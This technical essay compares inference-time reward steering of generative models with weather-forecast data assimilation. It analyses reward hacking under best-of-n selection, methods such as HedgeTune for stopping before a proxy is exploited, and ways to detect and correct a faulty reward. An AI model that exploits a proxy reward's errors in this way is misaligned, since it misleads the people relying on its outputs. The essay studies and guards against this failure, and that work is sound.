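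An alternative method steered each scaffold separately and, after every round, dropped the half with the worst scores from the second predictor. It avoided the bad scaffold, but its yield on the two targets tested was only 2.4 to 3.1 times the unsteered yield, compared with nearly five times for the shared budget. Both predictors are computer models, so neither result shows that the nanobodies would bind in a laboratory.

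Using too few particles can also hide a wrong reward. In the first table, the target's average reward at a variance of 9 is three standard deviations above the base average. The best of ten samples is on average only 1.5 standard deviations above it, so a sampler with ten particles steers much less strongly than its λ implies. If someone chooses λ by inspecting outputs from ten particles and then switches to 10,000, the steering gets stronger even though λ stays the same.

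### When more selection does harm

The true value can fall as selection gets stronger if the highest-scoring outputs are worse than those that score slightly lower. Researchers usually test this by treating one reward model as the truth and training weaker models, called proxies, to imitate its preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this set-up in 2022 and saw the true reward rise and then fall as they optimised the proxy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies when the fall has to happen.

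They replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the base model's outputs, from 0 to 1. Let g(u) be the average true reward of outputs at percentile u. Best-of-n then selects percentile u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹, and the average true reward is

the integral from 0 to 1 of g(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹.

As n grows, this density concentrates near u = 1. If g slopes downwards there, the true reward must eventually fall.

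One of their examples uses a g that rises slowly, peaks at the 92nd percentile with a value of 1, and drops to zero at the top. Their formula gives these averages:

| n | Average proxy percentile | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

Best-of-1,000 is worse than taking the first sample, although the proxy is a good guide for more than nine tenths of the outputs.

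Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall (reward hacking), a fall followed by a rise (which they call reward grokking), and decline from the start. They tell the patterns apart by the slopes of g at the lowest and highest percentiles. The slope at the top determines what happens at large n, but the slope at the bottom can mislead because the best-of-2 average depends on g at all percentiles. Moving from one sample to best-of-2 changes the average true reward by twice the covariance between g(u) and u, so the first extra sample helps exactly when the true reward and the proxy percentile are positively correlated.

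Their main theorem is too broad. It states that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward can change direction at most once as selection gets stronger. Suppose the true reward is 1 between the 40th and 60th percentiles and between the 98.5th and 99.5th, and zero elsewhere. The best-of-n average is then 0.21 at n = 1, 0.10 at n = 10, 0.39 at n = 100 and 0.007 at n = 1,000, so it falls, rises and falls again. The proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to a function that changes with n. The conclusion holds if g changes direction at most once, as it does in their example.

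### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n with two softer methods. Soft best-of-n draws n samples and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × reward). The choice is uniform at λ = 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. Best-of-Poisson, which they introduce, draws a random number of samples and keeps the one with the highest reward. That number is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, so μ = 10 uses 11 samples on average.

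The random number of samples brings the result very close to a tilted distribution. The density of the selected percentile is

(1 + μu) × exp(−μ(1 − u)),

which is nearly an exponential in u. For any μ, there is a λ that gives the same average percentile, and the divergences of the two distributions from the base model then differ by at most 0.007. This makes best-of-Poisson a cheap substitute for the tilted distribution, but only if percentiles serve as the reward. Tilting by the raw scores gives a different distribution when those scores are unevenly spread. Best-of-Poisson also follows a wrong reward as faithfully as a right one, and in the example above its true reward rises and falls too.

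HedgeTune is their method for stopping at the peak. It takes outputs with both proxy and true rewards, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves for the setting at which slightly more selection would neither raise nor lower the average true reward. For soft best-of-n, this is the setting at which the covariance between true reward and proxy percentile within a set of candidates averages zero. In the example, the equation for best-of-n gives n = √156, or about 12.5, and n = 12 and n = 13 are equally good.

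HedgeTune therefore needs access to the true objective, at least for a sample of outputs. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-time calibration with a stronger reward model or a language model as judge. But if that model is wrong too, HedgeTune finds the setting whose outputs score highest under that model.

The first test used a proxy with a known fault. A language model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and a reward model's scores served as the true reward. The proxy copied those scores except at the top, where it reversed the ranking. With more samples, the true reward under best-of-n and best-of-Poisson rose and then fell. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. True reward here means the chance that the chosen summary beat a random one by at least 10%.

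In the second test, the true reward came from AlpacaRM, a model trained on human preferences. The proxies were small models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of AlpacaRM's pairwise preferences, with either no label errors or a quarter of the labels wrong. Khalaf and colleagues scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Reward hacking was worse with wrong labels and with less training data. In some runs the true reward fell from the start, so the best choice was not to steer. In others it fell or stayed flat before rising at large n. Where it rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the same peak as the other methods and then stayed almost level as n grew.

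Independent Gaussian noise, as assumed in the earlier calculation, could not have caused these declines, so the proxies' errors were probably of a different kind. Even if the wrong labels are random, a reward model trained on them learns fixed errors, and selection then picks the texts whose scores those errors raise.

Calibration needs many true ratings of the kind of outputs that best-of-n tends to choose. Best-of-100 chooses an output above the 99th percentile 63% of the time, but a random sample of 1,000 rated outputs has only about ten in that range. HedgeTune's estimate of whether n = 100 is too many would rest largely on those ten. Rating extra outputs from the top few per cent would make the estimate more reliable than rating the same number at random.

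## How would anyone notice that the reward is wrong, and correct it?

HedgeTune needs true ratings to find the point where more selection stops helping. Weather centres have no equivalent, because nobody learns the true state of the atmosphere. They find faults in their instruments, forecasts and assumed error variances by comparing each new reading with a forecast made before it arrived. A steered sampler receives no new readings, so its operators have to arrange for some.

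### What innovations reveal

The innovation y − m is the reading's error minus the forecast's error, because the true value cancels. If neither source is biased and their errors are independent, innovations average zero and have variance

P + R.

In the thermometer example, with P = 4 and R = 1, a typical innovation is therefore √5, or about 2.2 °C. The reading of 35 °C in the first section gave an innovation of 16 °C, seven times as large. A forecaster who keeps a record of innovations would notice this at once.

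The usual summary of such a record is the consistency ratio, the average squared innovation divided by P + R, which should be close to one. With N independent Gaussian innovations, its standard deviation is about √(2/N), or 0.1 for 200 innovations. In the lake example, the filter predicts an average squared innovation of 1.05 after the twentieth cycle, but the real average is 2.5. The ratio is then 2.4, far enough from one that a modest number of readings would reveal the divergence.

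A centre that runs an ensemble can also check the shape of its forecast distribution. It adds a simulated instrument error to each member's predicted reading, finds the real reading's rank among these predictions, and counts how often each rank occurs. A chart of these counts, called a rank histogram, is flat for a reliable ensemble. If the members lie too close together, the histogram is U-shaped, because too many readings fall near or beyond the ensemble's extremes. With half the correct spread, about 26% of readings fall below the 10th percentile of a large ensemble and another 26% above the 90th, instead of 10% each. Too much spread produces a hump in the middle, and a bias produces a slope.

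### Why a failed check does not identify the fault

Suppose the squared innovations in the thermometer example average 10 instead of 5. The consistency ratio is 2, so something is wrong, but several explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | P | R | Correct gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast is worse than assumed | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| The thermometer is worse than assumed | 4 | 6 | 0.40 |
| Both are worse, in proportion | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |

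The gain in use is 0.8. It should rise if the forecast is at fault and fall by half if the thermometer is.

The check can also pass when the gain is wrong, because the innovation variance depends on the sum of P and R, while the gain depends on their ratio. If P is really 1 and R is really 4, the innovations still have a variance of 5 and the check's ratio is still one, but the correct gain is 0.2. With a gain of 0.8, the analysis has a squared error of 0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 4 = 2.6. That is larger than both the forecast's squared error of 1 and the 0.8 that the filter calculates for the analysis.

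A simulation by Ailliot, Bocquet and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Innovation-Based Methods*, separates the effect of getting the overall scale of the error variances wrong from the effect of getting their ratio wrong. They tracked a slowly varying quantity whose random changes and measurements both had an error variance of 1. With the correct variances, the typical error was 0.71 and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 95% of the time. When they made both assumed variances too small by the same factor, the estimates were just as accurate, but the intervals contained the true value only 36% of the time. Making both too large raised this to 100%. Changing only one of the variances made the estimates less accurate. A consistency ratio can detect a mistake in the overall scale, but it can miss a forecast error variance (P) that is too large combined with an observation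 error variance (R) that is too small.

Many centres therefore use a further set of checks, which Desroziers and colleagues proposed in 2005. These also use the distance between the reading and the analysis m′. If P and R are right, then

average of (y − m′)(y − m) = R.

In one dimension, this adds no information. The analysis leaves a fraction 1 − K of the innovation uncorrected, so the left-hand side is (1 − K) times the average squared innovation. With K = 0.8 and an average of 10, it gives R = 2 and leaves P = 8, the same ratio of P to R that the centre had already assumed. In the example where P and R are swapped, it returns the assumed R of 1, which makes the wrong value look correct.

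With many readings, a centre can separate forecast errors from instrument errors because the two have different patterns. A misplaced warm front causes similar forecast errors at two neighbouring stations, but their thermometers usually err independently. The covariance between the two stations' innovations is then P alone. A covariance of 4 would support the assumed values, and a covariance of 1 would show that they were swapped. Ailliot and colleagues describe a satellite study that used this method and attributed all correlation between nearby innovations to the forecast. If the instruments share an error, the method counts it as forecast error, and the centre raises the gain when it should lower it.

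Successive innovations can also reveal a wrong gain, because with the correct gain one innovation gives no information about the next. If the model carries errors forward unchanged, the covariance between successive innovations is (1 − K)P − KR, where P and R are the real variances. In the swapped example this is 0.2 − 3.2 = −3. The filter overcorrects, so a reading that is too high pulls the estimate up too far, and the next reading tends to fall below it. Ailliot and colleagues trace this method to work by Mehra in 1970. The method needs a stream of new readings whose errors are independent of the earlier ones.

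### The observation that steering lacks

A steered sampler has no such stream. Its "observation" is the assumption that the output is optimal (O = 1), which is the same in every run. Suppose the reward in the thermometer example peaks at 24 °C when it should peak at 21 °C. A thermometer that read 3 °C too high would produce innovations averaging 3 °C, which a forecaster would soon notice. The sampler draws outputs with a mean of 23 °C instead of 20.6 °C. Their variance is 0.8 in both cases, and there are no measurements to check them against.

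Sampler diagnostics do not compare the reward with anything outside it. The effective sample size, for example, measures how closely the samples follow the tilted distribution, and the divergence from the base model measures how far tilting has moved the distribution.

The constant Z, which corresponds to the probability of the observation, doesn't help anyone notice or correct a wrong reward either. Ailliot and colleagues describe how Dee, in 1995, chose the error variances that made the observed innovations most probable. That works because a likelihood must sum to one over all possible readings, so an error model that makes some readings more probable must make others less so. The exponentiated reward doesn't have to sum to one, so adding a constant to every score changes Z but not the samples.

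The distance between the reward's peak and the base model's typical output may resemble an innovation, but a large distance could mean either that the reward is faulty or that the user wants something unusual.

Rewards that come from real measurements are an exception. Someone who reconstructs an image from telescope data can use unsteered samples to predict the data and compare the prediction with what the telescope recorded, as a forecaster would.

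### Substitutes for fresh readings

The closest substitute is to ask people to rate steered outputs. These ratings add new information, and anyone who knows how noisy the reward is can predict them, so the rating minus its prediction serves as an innovation. Take best-of-100 when the true value and the reward's noise both have variance 1, as in the previous section. The winners score 3.55 above average on the proxy reward, and their true value should be 1.77 above average. If the raters' own errors also have variance 1, the average rating of 20 winners has a standard error of about 0.27. An average of 1.6 would be consistent with the prediction, but 0.8 would be 3.5 standard errors too low, which suggests that high scores contain more error than the assumed noise would produce.

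Low ratings could mean that the reward is wrong or only that the raters are harsh, which is the identifiability problem again. Mixing steered and unsteered outputs in one unlabelled batch and comparing their ratings cancels out harshness that applies equally to both. It does not remove biases that the raters share with the people whose preferences trained the reward. If both groups prefer confident answers to correct ones, the new ratings will agree with the faulty reward.

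A held-out reward model, not used in the steering, is a cheaper substitute. In the previous section's nanobody experiment, the held-out structure predictor rejected every design on the scaffold that received most of the computation. How much a held-out model can reveal depends on the errors it shares with the steering reward. The table splits the noise variance of 1 into a shared part and a separate part, again for best-of-100.

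| Shared part of the noise variance | Rise in steering reward | Rise in held-out reward | Rise in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 3.55 | 2.66 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

The held-out model gives the correct answer if it shares no error with the reward, but if all the error is shared, it also shows the whole rise, half of which is false.

A sampler can also compute how much several reward models disagree about each output, without involving a person. The variance of the difference between two models' scores is twice the variance of each model's separate noise. The shared noise cancels, as it did with the neighbouring thermometers. Disagreement is a good reason to reduce λ for an output, but models can agree because they share an error, so agreement is a poor reason to increase it. Potaptchik and colleagues steered images of tabby cats with three models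 of human preference, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, using the same prompt. Scoring the images steered with one model using the other two would be an easy test. But all three imitate people's preferences about generated images, so their errors probably overlap.

### Why judgments of unsteered outputs are weak evidence

If people have already judged outputs from the unsteered base model, one can weight each judgment by exp(λ × reward) so that together they represent steered outputs, but the effective sample size, defined in the previous section, may be small. When the variance of the log-weights is 4, a thousand such judgments are equivalent to only about 18 judgments of steered outputs. Reweighting is even less useful with gradient guidance, which can produce outputs that the base model would almost never generate and that nobody has therefore judged.

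Judging unsteered outputs also fails to reveal the winner's curse. In the best-of-100 example, a test on unsteered outputs would correctly find no bias, yet the reward overrates the winners by 1.77 on average.

### Variational bias correction

Weather centres estimate and remove biases as part of the analysis itself, with a method called variational bias correction. It models each instrument's bias as a weighted sum of predictors:

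bias = β₁p₁ + β₂p₂ + …

The centre can calculate the predictors p, but the weights β are unknown. The predictors at the UK's Met Office include a constant, the thickness of layers of the atmosphere and functions of the satellite's viewing angle, according to *The effective use of anchor observations in variational bias correction* (Francis, Fowler and colleagues, 2023). In every cycle, the centre estimates the weights together with the variables that describe the atmosphere, looking for the values that best fit the forecast, the previous weights and all the readings.

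The method has worked well on a large scale. Dee and Uppala (2009), in *Variational bias correction in ERA-Interim*, describe its use in a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather with one modern forecasting system. The estimated bias of a temperature sensor on the NOAA-14 satellite rose and fell over several years, in a pattern that closely matched the recorded temperature of the onboard warm target used to calibrate it. The analysis had apparently detected a real calibration error from its effect on the readings.

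The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in June 1991 showed both the strength and the weakness of bias correction. Volcanic particles lowered the radiation that an infrared instrument recorded in the tropics by the equivalent of about 0.5 °C, but the calculation that predicts satellite readings did not include the particles. An earlier reanalysis had responded by adding far too much moisture to the tropical atmosphere. ERA-Interim rightly treated the change as a bias and corrected for it instead.

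The particles also warmed the lower stratosphere by several degrees. A microwave instrument measured this warming accurately, but the forecast model did not include the particles either, so its forecasts became too cold. The discrepancy was nearly 3 °C. The correction again treated part of it as instrument bias, raising the bias estimate by about 0.45 °C and so removing about 15% of a true signal. Dee and Uppala conclude that the method adjusts readings to reduce the average innovation, whatever its cause.

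### How a correction imports the model's bias

The one-dimensional case shows why. If the instrument reads b_o too high on average and the forecast is b_f too high, the average innovation is

b_o − b_f.

An average innovation of +2 °C could mean that the instrument is 2 °C too warm, that the forecast is 2 °C too cold, or that each is off by 1 °C. The correction subtracts 2 °C from the readings in every case. If the forecast was 2 °C too cold, this makes correct readings 2 °C too cold as well. The innovations then average zero, so the check on their mean passes.

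Centres guard against this with anchor observations, trusted readings that they use without correction. A short calculation gives their effect. Once the weights β have settled, an instrument's corrected readings agree on average with the analysis. They therefore no longer shift it in either direction, and its bias depends only on the forecast and the anchors. If the anchor is unbiased and has error variance R_a, the bias of the analysis is

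b_f × R_a/(P + R_a).

The table applies this to a forecast that is always 2 °C too cold, with P = 4.

| Anchor observations | Bias of the analysis |
|---|---|
| None | −2.0 °C |
| One, with error variance 16 | −1.6 °C |
| Four, each with error variance 16 | −1.0 °C |
| One, with error variance 1 | −0.4 °C |

The number of corrected instruments does not appear in the formula. Without an anchor, a thousand accurate satellites would leave the analysis 2 °C too cold, because the centre would have corrected them all to match the forecast. This agrees with a 2016 result by Eyre, which Francis and colleagues extend, that the bias of the analysis approaches the bias of the model as the number of anchors falls. In a real cycle the anchors help a little more than in the table, because a better analysis also makes the next forecast less biased.

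### The precision, place and timing of anchors

The main anchors in weather forecasting are radiosondes, which are instruments carried by balloons, and radio occultation, which infers temperature from how the atmosphere bends navigation satellites' signals. Francis and colleagues prove that even with an anchor at every point of the model, some of the model's bias gets into the correction unless the anchors have no random error. This contamination becomes small when the anchors are more precise than the forecast. In a 40-variable version of the Lorenz-96 toy atmosphere, it grew steadily as they raised the anchors' typical error from a tenth of the biased instruments' typical error to ten times that level. They argue that adding anchors would have the same effect as making them more precise, because both give the anchors more weight, but they did not test this separately.

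The location of the anchors can matter more than their precision. Francis and colleagues put anchors at every second point and biased instruments at the points between. When the model was biased only where the instruments were, the anchors gave little protection, however strongly the forecast errors at neighbouring points were correlated. When the model had the same bias everywhere, strong correlations helped, because the model bias detected at the anchors also applied to the points between them. When the model was biased only at the anchors, strong correlations did harm by spreading the discrepancy to points where the forecast had been right. An anchor therefore protects the correction of a biased instrument only if the model has a similar bias at both locations.

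*The importance of the timing of anchor observations* (Fowler, Francis and colleagues, 2025) studies methods like 4D-Var, which fit all the readings in a window of several hours. The model's bias builds up during the window, so a late anchor gives more information about it. The bias correction was most accurate with anchors at the end of the window and the biased instruments halfway through. With the opposite arrangement and imprecise anchors, the average correction had the wrong sign by the third cycle. The instruments read 0.5 too high, and the correction pushed their readings even higher.

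Late anchors also have a drawback. To fit precise readings at the end of the window, the analysis offsets the model's warm bias by starting the window too cold. The initial state was therefore least biased when very precise anchors were placed halfway through the window. When the anchors were imprecise, the same placement gave the most biased initial state, because errors in the bias correction accumulated from cycle to cycle.

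A common measure of an observation's worth was also unreliable. It assigns each type of observation a share of the reduction in forecast error, and in some tests the corrected instruments got a larger share than the anchors. Yet when Fowler and colleagues removed half of each in turn, removing anchors always hurt the forecasts more. They explain that the measure leaves out the anchors' cumulative effect in keeping the other readings accurate. The harm from removing anchors also looked smaller when they checked the forecasts against the system's own later analyses instead of the truth.

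Anchors can also be biased, and Fowler and colleagues expect biased anchors to do more harm the more weight they receive. The designers of ERA-Interim, for example, used the highest channels of successive satellite instruments without correction to stop the upper stratosphere from drifting. Each instrument differed slightly from the one before, and Dee and Uppala report that the changeovers produced false jumps in the temperature record.

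ECMWF has tested a compromise between full bias correction and none. In *Constrained adaptive bias correction for satellite radiance assimilation*, Han and Bormann (2016) added a penalty on the size of the correction. They tried it on temperature readings from the upper stratosphere and on ozone readings, where ECMWF had until then treated certain channels as unbiased and left them uncorrected. The penalty stopped the corrections from drifting. It also let the system remove differences between satellites, which it could not do before.

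Such a penalty encodes a prior belief that instrument biases are small, and the result depends on whether that belief is right. In the example with P = 4, R = 1 and an average innovation of 2 °C, a penalty that corresponds to a typical bias of 1 °C gives a correction of a third of a degree, whether the forecast or the instrument is at fault. If the forecast is 2 °C too cold, the analysis is 0.67 °C too cold, compared with 2 °C under an unconstrained correction. If the instrument is 2 °C too warm, the analysis is 1.33 °C too warm, whereas an unconstrained correction would have removed the whole error.

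### Calibrating a reward against trusted judgments

The weather papers don't discuss rewards, so what follows is inference from their results. A set of trusted judgments that nobody uses to train the reward would serve as the anchor. The predictors would be features that might mislead the reward, such as length or a confident tone. Suppose an extra 100 words raise the reward by 0.6 points but the trusted rating by only 0.2. The correction should then subtract 0.4 points per 100 words. Without trusted ratings, a developer who suspected a bias towards length might remove the whole 0.6, including the 0.2 that reflects the real value of a fuller answer. The correction for Pinatubo removed part of a real warming in the same way.

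The choice of features also limits the damage a correction can do. Dee and Uppala point out that predictors based only on viewing angle are unlikely to absorb a model's errors, whereas predictors that depend on the air mass can. For a reward, the order in which a rater saw two answers is a safe feature because it has no connection with their quality, while length and tone are riskier because they can be related to it.

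Berry and Harlim (2016), in *Correcting biased observation model error in data assimilation*, describe a method that also accounts for uncertainty about the bias. They use past cases where both the true state and the reading are available to learn how the error depends on the reading. For each new reading, they subtract the expected error and add the variance of the remaining error to R. They tested the method on simulated data, including satellite readings distorted by clouds.

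The same steps would work for a reward with a peak. Suppose the reward in the thermometer example peaks at 21 °C with λ = 0.5, and trusted judgments of similar outputs indicate that this peak is 0.5 °C too high, with an error variance of 3. The corrected peak is 20.5 °C, and R rises from 1 to 4, so λ falls to 0.125. The steered mean becomes 19.75 °C instead of 20.6 °C. The method automatically steers less where the judgments are sparse or inconsistent.

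The results on place and timing suggest that trusted judgments should cover steered outputs, at the reward strength and on the kinds of prompt in use. Judgments of short factual answers will not correct a reward's errors on long essays unless the errors on both have the same cause. After any increase in λ, the sampler produces the outputs that were judged less often, so the developer needs new judgments. When a new group of raters takes over, having both groups rate some of the same outputs would show whether a jump in the ratings comes from the raters or from the model.

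Judgments from the language model being steered are the riskiest to calibrate the reward with. The model can easily rate thousands of texts, but using its ratings to correct the reward is like correcting satellite measurements against the forecast. Suppose the reward scores long answers correctly and the model overrates them by 2 points. The reward will look 2 points too low on long answers, so the correction adds 2 points. The reward then matches the model's ratings, and steering favours the long answers that the model already overrated.

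Adding human ratings does not solve this if the calculation treats the model's errors as independent. Suppose each human or machine rating has an error variance of 1. The average of 100 human ratings then has an error variance of 0.01, and the average of 10,000 machine ratings appears to have an error variance of 0.0001. Weighting the two averages by their apparent precision leaves 99% of the machine's bias in the result. A developer would have to add a variance for the bias that all the machine ratings share, and only the human ratings can reveal that bias.

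Reusing a trusted set also makes it a less reliable check. A weather centre launches new balloons every day, but a developer may compare many versions of a reward with the same 200 judgments. Suppose 50 versions each agree with the trusted raters 70% of the time, and their chance errors on the set are independent. The version that scores highest on the set will appear to agree about 77% of the time. Choosing that version is a form of best-of-n, with the trusted judgments as the proxy reward, so the final check needs judgments that were not used to choose it.

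## Which kind of inflation carries over to steering?

Even a reward calibrated against trusted judgments keeps some error, and a sampler that ignores this error steers too hard. The standard remedy at weather centres for errors that their filters leave out is covariance inflation, which enlarges the ensemble's spread. Whitaker and Hamill report in *Evaluating methods for representing model error using ensemble data assimilation* that every ensemble Kalman filter in weather prediction compensates for missing error in this or a similar way. But covariance inflation widens the forecast, which corresponds to the base model in steering, and widening the base model gives a wrong reward more influence. Reducing that influence requires inflating R, the error variance of the observation, which in steering means lowering λ.

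### Ways to inflate an ensemble

Multiplicative inflation multiplies the forecast error variance by a factor f, usually a little above one:

P → f × P.

In practice, the filter multiplies each member's distance from the ensemble mean by √f. Additive inflation instead gives each member a random perturbation with mean zero and variance q:

P → P + q.

In the thermometer example, with P = 4 and R = 1, either multiplying P by f = 1.5 or adding q = 2 raises P to 6 and the gain from 0.80 to 0.86. The two methods differ only when there are many variables. Multiplication enlarges the existing differences between members, while random perturbations can also add differences in new directions.

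A constant inflation factor causes trouble where there are few observations. If f is 1.1 and nothing reduces the variance, the variance grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 cycles. *Inflation Schemes*, from the documentation of the University of Maryland's UMD-LETKF filter, gives the deep ocean as a place where this can make a filter diverge.

Relaxation methods avoid the problem by restoring only part of the spread that the update removed. One version, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2004, acts on each member's deviation from the mean:

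new deviation = (1 − w) × deviation after the update + w × deviation before it.

Whitaker and Hamill's own version acts on the ensemble's standard deviation, and then stretches the updated members to match:

new spread = (1 − w) × spread after the update + w × spread before it.

With the thermometer, the update reduces the spread from 2 to 0.89 °C. Relaxation with w = 0.5 raises it to 1.45 °C, which stretches the deviations by 62%. With a poor thermometer (R = 16), the update reduces the spread only to 1.79 °C, and the same w stretches the deviations by 6%. Where there is no observation, the update doesn't reduce the spread, so relaxation leaves the deviations unchanged.

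Adaptive schemes estimate the amount of inflation from the innovations. The simplest rule picks the f that makes their average square equal to its predicted value:

f = (average squared innovation − R)/P.

In the University of Reading lecture *The Ensemble Kalman filter, Part II*, Pasmans describes a many-variable version and the alternative of adjusting f until the rank histogram is flat. DART, data assimilation software from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, offers schemes whose inflation factor varies over time, or over both time and place.

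The rule assumes that R is correct. In the previous section's example, where the squared innovations averaged 10, it gives f = 2.25 and raises the gain to 0.9, which is correct if the large innovations come from forecast error. If they come from the thermometer instead, with an error variance of 6, inflation raises the squared error of the analysis from 4.0 to 4.9. The forecast alone would have had a squared error of 4.

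### Which error each method suits

Whitaker and Hamill compared the methods on a simulated atmosphere with two levels. The "true" weather came from a finer version of the model than the filter used, so the filter had model error as well as sampling error from having only 20 members. It received simulated readings from 1,022 locations every 12 hours for 1,000 cycles.

Among the multiplicative methods, relaxing the spread gave the smallest errors and depended least on the exact setting. Relaxing the deviations did better than a constant factor, but its errors became very large once w passed its best value. Restoring the same deviations every cycle lines the members up along the few directions in which errors grow fastest. An adaptive scheme by Anderson needed little tuning and did about as well as relaxing the spread with the best setting.

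Additive inflation alone did better than all of these, and combining it with relaxation of the spread did better still. The lowest error, in a measure that combines wind and temperature, was 8.6 m/s, with w = 0.5 and perturbations drawn from the coarse model's actual errors and multiplied by 1.4. A weather centre doesn't know its model's actual errors, but random 12-hour changes in the coarse model's own weather worked almost as well, with an error of 8.8 m/s.

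Whitaker and Hamill separated the causes with two further experiments. When they removed the model error by giving the filter the finer model, relaxation alone did better than any combination. When they reduced the sampling error by using 200 members, additive inflation alone was best. They conclude that multiplicative inflation suits errors introduced by the filter, which matter most where observations have a large effect, and that additive inflation suits model errors, which don't depend on the observations.

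Forecasting centres use both kinds of inflation. Whitaker, Pegion and Hamill report in *Representing model uncertainty in data assimilation (using ensembles)* that the US operational filter relaxed the spread with w = 0.9 and added perturbations taken from the differences between 48-hour and 24-hour forecasts for the same time. They also summarise Canadian tests of more physical alternatives, in which the typical innovation was 3.14 with additive inflation and 3.34 to 3.43 when random disturbances inside the model replaced it.

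Inflation is not always necessary. *Adaptive covariance inflation in the ensemble Kalman filter by Gaussian scale mixtures* (Raanes, Bocquet and Carrassi, 2019) lists when it helps in an ideal case, where the filter knows the model and all the error variances, and every distribution is Gaussian.

| Ensemble size | Filter and model | Inflate? |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Any | No |
| More members than variables | Filter adds random noise | Yes |
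| More members than variables | Nonlinear model | Yes |
| More members than variables | No random noise, linear model | No |
| No more members than variables | Any | Yes |

In the ideal case, inflation is needed only because the ensemble is limited in size. Raanes and colleagues treat inflation for other faults, such as model error, as a pragmatic last step after any method that uses what the centre knows about the fault. Without localisation, the filter will diverge however much the centre inflates if the ensemble has no more members than there are directions in which errors persist or grow. Inflation also doesn't remove bias because, as Li (2009) points out, these methods account for the spread of the model's errors but not their mean.

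### Widening the base model strengthens a wrong reward

Suppose again that the reward in the thermometer example peaks at 24 °C when it should peak at 21 °C. The correct steered mean is 20.6 °C, and the table shows the effect of inflating P or R.

| Change | P | R | λ | Gain | Steered mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 23.0 °C | 0.80 |
| P doubled | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 23.4 °C | 0.89 |
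| P quadrupled | 16 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 23.7 °C | 0.94 |
| R doubled | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 22.3 °C | 1.33 |
| R quadrupled | 4 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 21.5 °C | 2.00 |

Inflating P moves the samples towards the wrong peak. It also restores little variety, because the variance of the result cannot exceed R. Inflating R moves the mean back towards the base model and lets the variance rise as far as P. With a reward that has no peak, such as x itself, inflating P does even more harm, because doubling P doubles the shift in the mean.

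Stretching the samples after steering doesn't help much, because it restores variety around the wrong mean of 23 °C. A weather filter benefits from extra spread after an update because it then gives more weight to new readings, which can correct the mean, but a sampler has no new readings to use.

Relaxation does have a useful counterpart if one applies it to probabilities instead of to spread. Raise the tilted distribution to the power 1 − w, multiply it by the base model's probability to the power w, and rescale. The result is proportional to

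base probability × exp((1 − w) × λ × reward).

This is tempering, which is ordinary steering with a lower reward strength λ. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/f multiplies R by f and divides λ by f. The change has to be made to the reward itself, because multiplying its gradient by 1/f gives a different distribution.

Weather filters also inflate R, but for a different reason. Pasmans describes a local filter that analyses one grid point at a time and gives distant readings a larger R, so their influence fades gradually instead of stopping at a boundary. A sampler could similarly lower λ for outputs that differ greatly from those the raters judged.

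### Changing the base model's temperature

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, adjust the base model and the reward separately. Their target is

(base probability)^α × exp(λ × reward).

Raising a Gaussian base model to the power α divides P by α. Setting α to 1/2 is therefore multiplicative inflation with f = 2, and it gives the reward more influence. An α above one sharpens the base model and gives the reward less influence. With α = 4 in the example above, the gain is 0.5 and the steered mean is 21.5 °C, the same as when R is quadrupled. But the steered variance is 0.5 instead of 2, so sharpening also makes the samples less varied.

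In many tasks this drawback is acceptable because the aim is one correct answer. Wang and colleagues tested the method on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with pictures, using the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B. Sampling the model's answers gave 63.4% accuracy, and always taking its most probable answer gave 66.1%. They paired the model with an artificial reward that favoured the correct answer at a rate they could set, chose α and λ using 200 questions, and tested on 4,041 others.

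With an accurate reward, the best α was close to zero, which practically ignores the base model. The best α was larger when the reward was moderately accurate. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, the best λ was negative. Such a reward reliably points to wrong answers, so steering away from it improves accuracy. HedgeTune keeps α at one and does not allow negative λ, so in that case it could only switch the reward off.

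The same idea extends to several models, each with its own weight. Wang and colleagues call this a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP. They tried it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with four small language models. One model generated up to 200 answers to each problem, and each of the four scored every answer by the probability it assigned to that answer. They set the weights using 200 problems with known solutions. The table gives the accuracy on 1,119 other problems, averaged over different numbers of generated answers.

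| Model proposing answers | One sample | Drawing from the pool | Pool's top answer | Strongest best-of-n baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 60.1% | 62.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 64.2% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 76.9% | 75.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 84.5% |

Most of the improvement over one sample also appears with best-of-n. The weights suggest this is because the pool mainly let a better model choose among the answers. When Gemma proposed them, its own weight was about zero and that of Phi, the strongest model, was 33.9. Calibration added another 1.4 to 3.4 points for the three weaker models and nothing for Phi. It required known solutions, as HedgeTune does.

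### Uncertainty about the reward's peak

Lowering λ by a fixed factor treats the reward as equally unreliable in every case. If someone can estimate how uncertain the reward is, the estimate can set the amount. Suppose a quadratic reward has its peak at a, but a is uncertain, with mean â and variance s². Averaging the likelihood exp(−(x − a)²/2R) over the possible values of a gives a constant times

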